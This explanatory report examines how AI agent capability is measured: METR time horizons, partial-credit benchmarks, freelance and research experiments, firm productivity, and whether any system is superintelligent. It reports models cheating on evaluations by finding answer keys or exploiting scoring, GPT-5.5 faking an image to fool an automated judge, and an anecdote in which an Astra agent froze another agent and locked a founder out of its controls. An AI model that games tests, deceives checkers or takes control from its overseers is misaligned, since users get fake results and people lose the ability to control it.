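| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, and the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may also be somewhat high.

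The uncertainty is much larger than the correction. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To find an upper limit, METR needs tasks that a model fails at, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR called the result "extremely noisy". METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, so it gave only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

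On 20 November METR published an update that uses much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That would be roughly 40 hours, presumably at a 50% success rate. The figure is third-hand, so it is safer to treat it as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

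### A constant chance of failure

Someone who can do a day's work can usually do two days' work, so it may seem odd that an agent could manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains it with the mathematics of radioactive decay. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work the task contains. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

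success rate = 2^(−t/h)

To find the horizon for some other success rate p, multiply h by ln(p)/ln(0.5). An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have these horizons:

| Required success rate | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, well short of the 5.2 hours predicted by the half-life model. Earlier AI models fell short too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with a predicted 93 minutes.

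Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies, and they probably succeed more often at very long ones. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both of Mythos Preview's horizons with the 50% horizon taken as exactly 16 hours, gives a 24% success rate on 64-hour tasks, while the half-life model gives 6%. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, compared with 14 under the half-life model. These figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

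In May, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance. At all." The 80% figures provide a little evidence about reliability, and they support his point, because Mythos Preview's horizon is four-fifths shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

One explanation for the gap is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task, perhaps by misunderstanding it, and less likely to fail later. Ord adopted this view in 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

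But Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper that tasks of the same length could also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4.5 hours on half of all tasks and 128 hours on the other half, and its failure rate never changes during a task. Its overall success rate would be 50% at 16 hours and 80% at a little over three hours, almost exactly the figures for Mythos Preview. On longer tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier half, so the average failure rate seems to fall.

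*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no horizon curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs can help show whether the rate changes. If it is constant within each task, two runs of a four-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one run of an eight-hour task, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the rate falls during a task, the eight-hour run should succeed more often, because its second half is less likely to fail than a fresh four-hour run.

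When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The results suggested a rising rate for five leading models in the older data, but in the newer data they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, which these data can't confirm. Only experiments that observe the same task at several lengths could settle the question.

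There is better evidence that difficulty varies. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. A model with a 16-hour horizon may therefore succeed consistently on some 16-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. In another analysis Zhao cites, which allowed for this variation, the 80% horizon differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether it meant 80% success on a typical task or on average across all tasks.

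### Small improvements per step

Because errors add up, high reliability on long tasks looks distant, but small gains in accuracy per step can also greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and the agent must get every one right. With 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a chain of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) draws attention to this effect. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement is less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation, even though the agent can finish a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success.

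An agent needs higher accuracy on each step if it must succeed more than half the time. To finish a 100-step chain 99% of the time, it needs about 99.99% accuracy per step. Ord's pessimistic table and the optimistic result both come from multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent and no later step can repair an earlier failure.

Real agents repair some of their mistakes. A coding agent may write a faulty line, then fix it when a test fails. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without a lasting error then rises from 69 to 693. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons that horizons have grown, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better tool use.

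Dependence between steps can also hurt. An agent that misreads a specification at the third step may do the next hundred steps correctly for the wrong task, and its tests may pass because it wrote them from the same misreading.

People seem to recover from mistakes better than the agents of early 2025 did. In METR's data, human testers had about a 50% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have halved every 1.5 hours, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord mistakenly gives this prediction as 6.25%, which understates the contrast with the real figure. Recovery may not be the whole explanation, because testers differ in ability, and combining the results of strong and weak testers produces the same kind of long tail as combining easy and hard tasks.

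### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

A model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks close to it in length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered for leading models at the time. Solving one or two more of them would have raised a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies already train their models to do.

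The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors affect the trend much less, because they shift the horizons of old and new models together.

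METR thinks its times are too long for a different reason. The testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would, and someone who already knew it would finish sooner. An eight-hour horizon is therefore not equivalent to a day's work by an experienced employee.

Even the shape of the curve is approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds that, overall, the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The 99% horizons of 4 and 14 minutes calculated above both fall in that range, which is another reason not to rely on either.

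The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats several differences that METR had listed. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. The last difference matters for the half-life model, because an agent can retry a failed command but can't take back an email sent to the wrong client. In work with many irreversible steps, errors would add up more as Ord's original model describes, and horizons would probably be shorter.

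A model's time horizon on tidy tasks can be treated as a rough upper limit for messier work of the same kind, because a model that can't finish a well-specified eight-hour programming task is unlikely to finish a vague one. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers is therefore too strong. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR expects horizons outside software to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer.

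The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can now complete longer programming tasks, but they don't seem to have gained equally good judgement.

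### When a model cheats

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores.

How METR scores runs in which a model cheats can affect the result more than anything else in its method. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider these figures robust.

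The differences are so large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails at three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with the same slope as Mythos Preview's, these rates correspond to horizons of about 12, 28 and 55 hours.

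The lowest figure is the most relevant to users, because a fake result is useless to them. But it may understate Sol's capability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest figure mainly measures how well the model can satisfy a scoring program.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

Horizons estimated from real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour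 research tasks* adds that success was higher in communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than in building research infrastructure (43%).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published similar figures. He had already adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

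A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar answer. If the 46% rate applies to tasks of about 2.8 hours and the 35% rate to tasks of about 5.7 hours, fitting METR's type of curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is a long extrapolation from only two points, but it shows that agents can finish nearly half of three-hour tasks and still be unreliable at half-hour ones.

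Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work, but that comparison relies on extrapolating to newer models. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times his figure of 16 minutes, or 15 times if we use the four hours he reads from METR's chart. Differences in human timing could account for much of this gap. Naam says an expert in a particular field might finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a job that METR would time at three hours might count as 20 minutes at OpenAI.

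Timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because OpenAI had newer models than Mythos Preview in the period its October figures cover, and those models should have done better. The rest may come from unclear goals, unfamiliar code and results that no program can check. For a manager deciding what to delegate, OpenAI's figures are more useful than METR's if the work resembles AI research.

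## Whole jobs done without human help

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of jobs, but most tests of agents measure tasks, and a few measure projects. In accounting, reconciling one bank statement is a task. Preparing a company's annual accounts so that the client accepts and pays for them is a project. The company's own accountant has a job, which includes deciding what needs doing, chasing late paperwork, remembering what went wrong last year and answering for the result. An agent that finishes a three-hour piece of research at OpenAI has done a task, which is much less than holding a researcher's job.

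Todd reads the charter as requiring an AI that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job. In early 2026 he thought AI clearly did not yet meet that standard, although models could do more and more of the office tasks that take less than a day.

### Partial credit

Some headline scores give credit for unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) introduced a test of 108 computer workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim requires. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

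The scoring program compares the final result with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. Each task gets a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives two ways to combine the scores of N tasks:

Partial = 100 × (sum of all the scores) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

If an agent passes 95% of checkpoints and its failures are scattered at random, its partial score is 95%, but it completes only about 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints each.

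The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure counts partial completion, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial score. It doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished, because an agent that got every task 72.6% right would score the same without finishing any.

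Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional workflows, gives Astra's result both ways. The table combines the 122-task leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with figures for a large Chinese model from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Model | Test | Score with partial credit | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | OSWorld 2.0 | 53.3% | 21.2% |
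| GPT-6 Astra | Agents' Last Exam | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Agents' Last Exam | 77.4% | 45.9% |

At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. That score falls between the two in the table and may come from a different version of the test.

Partial credit is a misleading measure of unattended work, though it is fair when someone plans to finish the work and can see what is missing. An expenses claim with one wrong figure might earn 96% of the points, but the employee would still have submitted a false claim.

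The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* were good at clicking, typing and writing code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Shepard and Salimans (2026) designed AutomationBench at Zapier, a company that connects business software. An agent has to find the right functions in several programs, follow a policy document, ignore misleading records and put correct data in every system. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the public version has 600 tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, and an agent gets credit only if it completes the whole task on its first attempt.

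The best models scored below 10% in April 2026, and Astra scored 41.4% in September, a large improvement in five months. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear, because Zapier's announcement, reposted in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, gives Sol 28.8%, while Goldstuck gave it 18.1%. The two figures may come from different effort settings. Astra still left more than half of the workflows wrong or incomplete.

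### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. They vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and they agree 94.4% of the time.

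The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test launched in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 also leads Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which has no entry for Astra.

Some of this increase came from better harnesses, which gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Those are reasonable conditions for testing whether AI can do a project, and Fable 5 still failed about 84% of the projects. Scale Labs analysed failed projects and found that 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too early, with some having several faults.

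The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because freelancers submitted samples of work they had already finished, and the researchers removed those that were not of professional quality. A randomly chosen freelancer given a new brief would sometimes miss a deadline or disappoint the client, so the human success rate would be below 100%, though surely far above 15.8%.

Success did not fall as projects got longer. Models could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Time horizons, which work well for software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do a freelance project.

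OpenAI's test of 44 occupations, GDPval, gave much more favourable results in the same month. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. Astra has no GDPval score from its launch to compare with this 2025 result.

Both results from October 2025 can be right. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval covers work that suits language models and is common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration. The projects in their own study require far more design, video and 3D modelling. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when given more context, which a person has to supply in an ordinary job.

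Neither test covers a whole job. The freelance projects exclude work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work whose results take time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on both tests to rise with practical usefulness. But the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could do all the work of a profession. A better test would be to give an agent a real post for three months, with as much supervision as a colleague would get, and count how often someone had to step in.

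### Research without a researcher

Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and his colleagues tested something closer to a job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to run experiments and write a paper. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

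The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 co-authors who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People stepped in only to fix a harness bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it chose the first after five hours. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half their budget unused, and both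 papers exceeded the page limit.

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they were the people best able to judge the answers, and the scores were far apart. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Two research questions are a very small sample, and neither model is current. The experiments are good evidence about the models of mid-2026, but they don't show whether Astra or Fable 5.2 would do better.

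OpenAI found that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, Help Net Security reported in September. The agents' success rate on tasks of that length is therefore more than twice as high when assisted work is counted as when only unaided work is.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is the strongest example on the other side. Porting means rewriting a program in another language while keeping its behaviour the same. Agents working under one engineer ported Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. Reading that much in eight hours would mean reading about 100 lines a minute, so the engineer can't have checked most of it by eye.

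A port is unusually easy to check, however, because the new program should give the same output as the old one for the same input. In the research experiments, nobody could give the agents an equivalent check for whether a question was worth pursuing or an answer was convincing. The Bun port therefore shows that agents can complete an enormous project when its goal is exact and automatic tests can find most mistakes. An engineer was in charge of the port, though, so it wasn't done without human help.

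### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the check finds every failure and the person then redoes the work by hand, her average time per task is:

c + (1 − p) × T

When the agent succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, she spends an average of 0.8 hours per task redoing its failures. If a check takes one hour, her total is 1.8 hours, and the agent saves her more than half of her time. If a check takes three hours, her total is 3.8 hours, and the agent saves her only 12 minutes. If a check takes 3.2 hours or more, the agent saves her no time, even before counting the time she spends writing instructions.

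She could also skip the check. If a failure that gets through takes D hours to fix, she will spend 0.2 × D hours on average fixing failures. Skipping a one-hour check therefore saves time only if D is less than nine hours. A typo in an internal memo would take less than that to fix, but a wrong figure in a tax return might take more.

An agent that could detect its own failures would be far more useful. If it flagged exactly the 20% of results that were wrong, she would check nothing and spend an average of 0.8 hours per task. Current agents may be a long way from this, since the most accurate model in the Princeton study of reliability could barely distinguish its successes from its failures.

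AI could also do the checking, but that has worked badly for freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work matched people's. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people must have rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one of these, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, but a judge could notice that only by opening the 3D file.

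A model that usually fails can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. At Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, a client with an 11.5-hour project would save time on average if checking took less than about 1.8 hours. Checking a logo might take one minute. Money could be a bigger obstacle. The average project cost $633, so if success didn't depend on price, an attempt would save about $100 on average before the cost of running the model. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and an attempt that used all of it would lose money on average.

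### Effects in firms

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a large firm's output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is added.

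He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers over 28 months. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

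The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not seem to be splitting their work to reach the target. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring, but reversals are a crude measure of quality that would miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. The company was also an especially favourable place for AI because it did not limit its developers' use of the tools.

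More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The effect on profit is smaller still, or at least harder to see. In *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was unchanged at 37%. The survey can't show whether the effect grew within those firms. Competition may also pass the benefit to customers through lower prices, in which case AI could be very productive without raising profits.

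Freelance work has not disappeared either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with the freelance marketplace Upwork and published on 10 November, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients are evidently still paying people for such work, but the findings don't show how many other projects they have given to AI instead. Both companies also benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers complement each other.

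### Unreliable systems or slow organisations?

Agents may have had little effect on profits because they still make too many mistakes to work alone. Or they may be good enough, but firms have not yet changed how they work. He and colleagues cite research showing that the computers companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions. For example, a programmer who writes code twice as fast won't double a firm's sales if the legal department still takes a month to approve each product.

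On the freelance projects, the agent gets a complete brief, all the files and a day to work, with no meetings or approvals, and it still usually fails. Slow organisations therefore can't explain these results. For projects of this kind, unreliability was clearly the main obstacle in mid-2026.

Individual users' complaints also suggest that the systems themselves are an obstacle, because these users didn't need to reorganise a company to use them. The thezvi blogger found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and still did most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5. Other users complained that Astra interrupted long jobs. These are only anecdotes, though. People who are annoyed with a product are more likely to write about it, and nobody counted the jobs Astra did well.

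The results from firms fit both explanations. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Agents may work less well on old code, or the teams responsible for it may have older habits. The review queue also has both causes. Firms need reviewers because agents make mistakes, and the queue grows because firms haven't found a faster way to review.

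To test whether slow organisation or unreliability is the main problem, a firm could keep some randomly chosen teams on the same model for a year while the others received every upgrade. If slow organisation is the main problem, the teams with the old model should keep improving as they learn to use it. If unreliability is, their gains should level off and the upgraded teams should pull ahead. He and colleagues saw gains grow for nine months after developers adopted AI, but three major models were released during the study, so they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

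New companies offer another comparison because they have no old procedures to change. If organisation is holding established firms back, a new company built around agents should need far fewer people than an established rival to serve the same number of customers with the same models. If both need about the same number of people to correct the agents' work, the limit is the models rather than organisation.

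Firms could learn more right away by recording why people intervene. People are making up for an agent's unreliability when they stop it because it misread a contract, but not when they stop it because company policy requires a manager's signature, unless the policy exists because agents misread contracts.

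## Whether any system qualifies as superintelligent

No AI system on the market in late 2026 is superintelligent under the usual definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. GPT-6 Astra falls far short of that, having left more than half of AutomationBench's office workflows wrong or incomplete.

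Superintelligence requires more than outperforming every human at one task. Machines have been superhuman at chess for almost thirty years, since Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but they are not generally called superintelligent.

"Levels of AGI," by Morris and colleagues, defines artificial superintelligence, its top level, less strictly than Bostrom does. A general system qualifies if it outperforms every human at most non-physical tasks, even by a small margin, while Bostrom's definition requires a large margin in almost all domains.

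Politicians use "superintelligence" more loosely. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies police themselves. The title is wrong as a description of the products those companies sold that month, so it makes sense only as a name for future systems or for advanced AI in general. In *2027*, a post on a personal blog, therandomarchivist also alludes to an executive order in which Trump declared AI systems superintelligent, but gives no details.

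### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed:** a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective:** a large number of lesser intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
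- **Quality:** a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

A system might settle a century-old mathematical problem, as Claude did when it proved the Riemann hypothesis with an expert's help, and still be too unreliable for routine office work. Such a system isn't a speed superintelligence, because people can do some things that it can't do at any speed. It isn't a quality superintelligence either, because its advantage covers only one field. Many great mathematicians would also be bad at office work, but nobody claims that they exceed other people in virtually all fields. Making the system reliable would only bring its office work up to the human level, and Bostrom's definition requires performance far above that.

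Tens of thousands of copies of an expert-level agent are a harder case, and perhaps a realistic one. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026, predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents.

Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents, each as productive per hour as a human expert. They work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they do the work of 126,000 experts. That is an enormous research staff, but some companies employ more people, and the world has millions of researchers. To qualify as a collective superintelligence, the agents would have to work much faster than people or cooperate far better.

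Numbers also can't always replace quality. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against Kasparov over the internet, voting on each move with advice from strong young players. They lost, although they played much better than most of them could have alone.

Agents may also fail to cooperate. thezvi relays an account from a start-up whose lead agent stopped working after a founder's question about an old security flaw triggered a content filter. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the founder out of his main means of controlling it. This is one company's story, but an organisation of 30,000 agents would have many more chances to fail this way.

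| Form | The mathematician that can't do office work | Tens of thousands of expert-level agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No, because it fails at ordinary tasks | Only if each agent can do everything a person can, much faster; extra copies don't help |
| Collective | No, because it is a single system | Only if together they far outperform every existing organisation in many fields |
| Quality | No, because its advantage covers one field | No, because each is only at expert level |

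The agents in this example are also better than real ones. Real agents are expert at some tasks and poor at others, so copying them multiplies their weaknesses as well as their strengths.

### The feedback condition

Many people expect superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, in which each advance in AI speeds up the next. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned that this machine could design a better one, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

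Good's conclusion doesn't follow if improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. How long the later improvements take then depends on how much each one speeds up research.

| Each improvement makes research | Months taken by successive improvements |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times faster | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
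| 2 times faster | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times faster | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |

In the top row, progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research. To keep the pace steady, each gain must speed up research enough that the next gain takes the same amount of time, and progress accelerates only if the next gain takes less. In the bottom row, the times never add up to more than 36 months, so an unlimited number of improvements would fit into three years. Real progress couldn't continue like that, because running experiments and building chips take time.

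Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this condition into something measurable. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Their condition, in simplified form, is:

a × b × c > 1

- a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power.
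- b is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- c is the number of points that a model gains from a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency.

They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a is 1. They put c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. In the past, companies tripled their research effort by hiring people and buying chips. For the loop to sustain itself, the seven-point gain would have to triple the effort instead, which requires b to be about 0.15, or 15% more research effort per point.

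The observed figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is about 4%.

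Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is tentative, and different inputs could reverse it. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Changing only that input would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return per point to keep rising as models become more useful.

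### Where the loop can break

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic faces this limit because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

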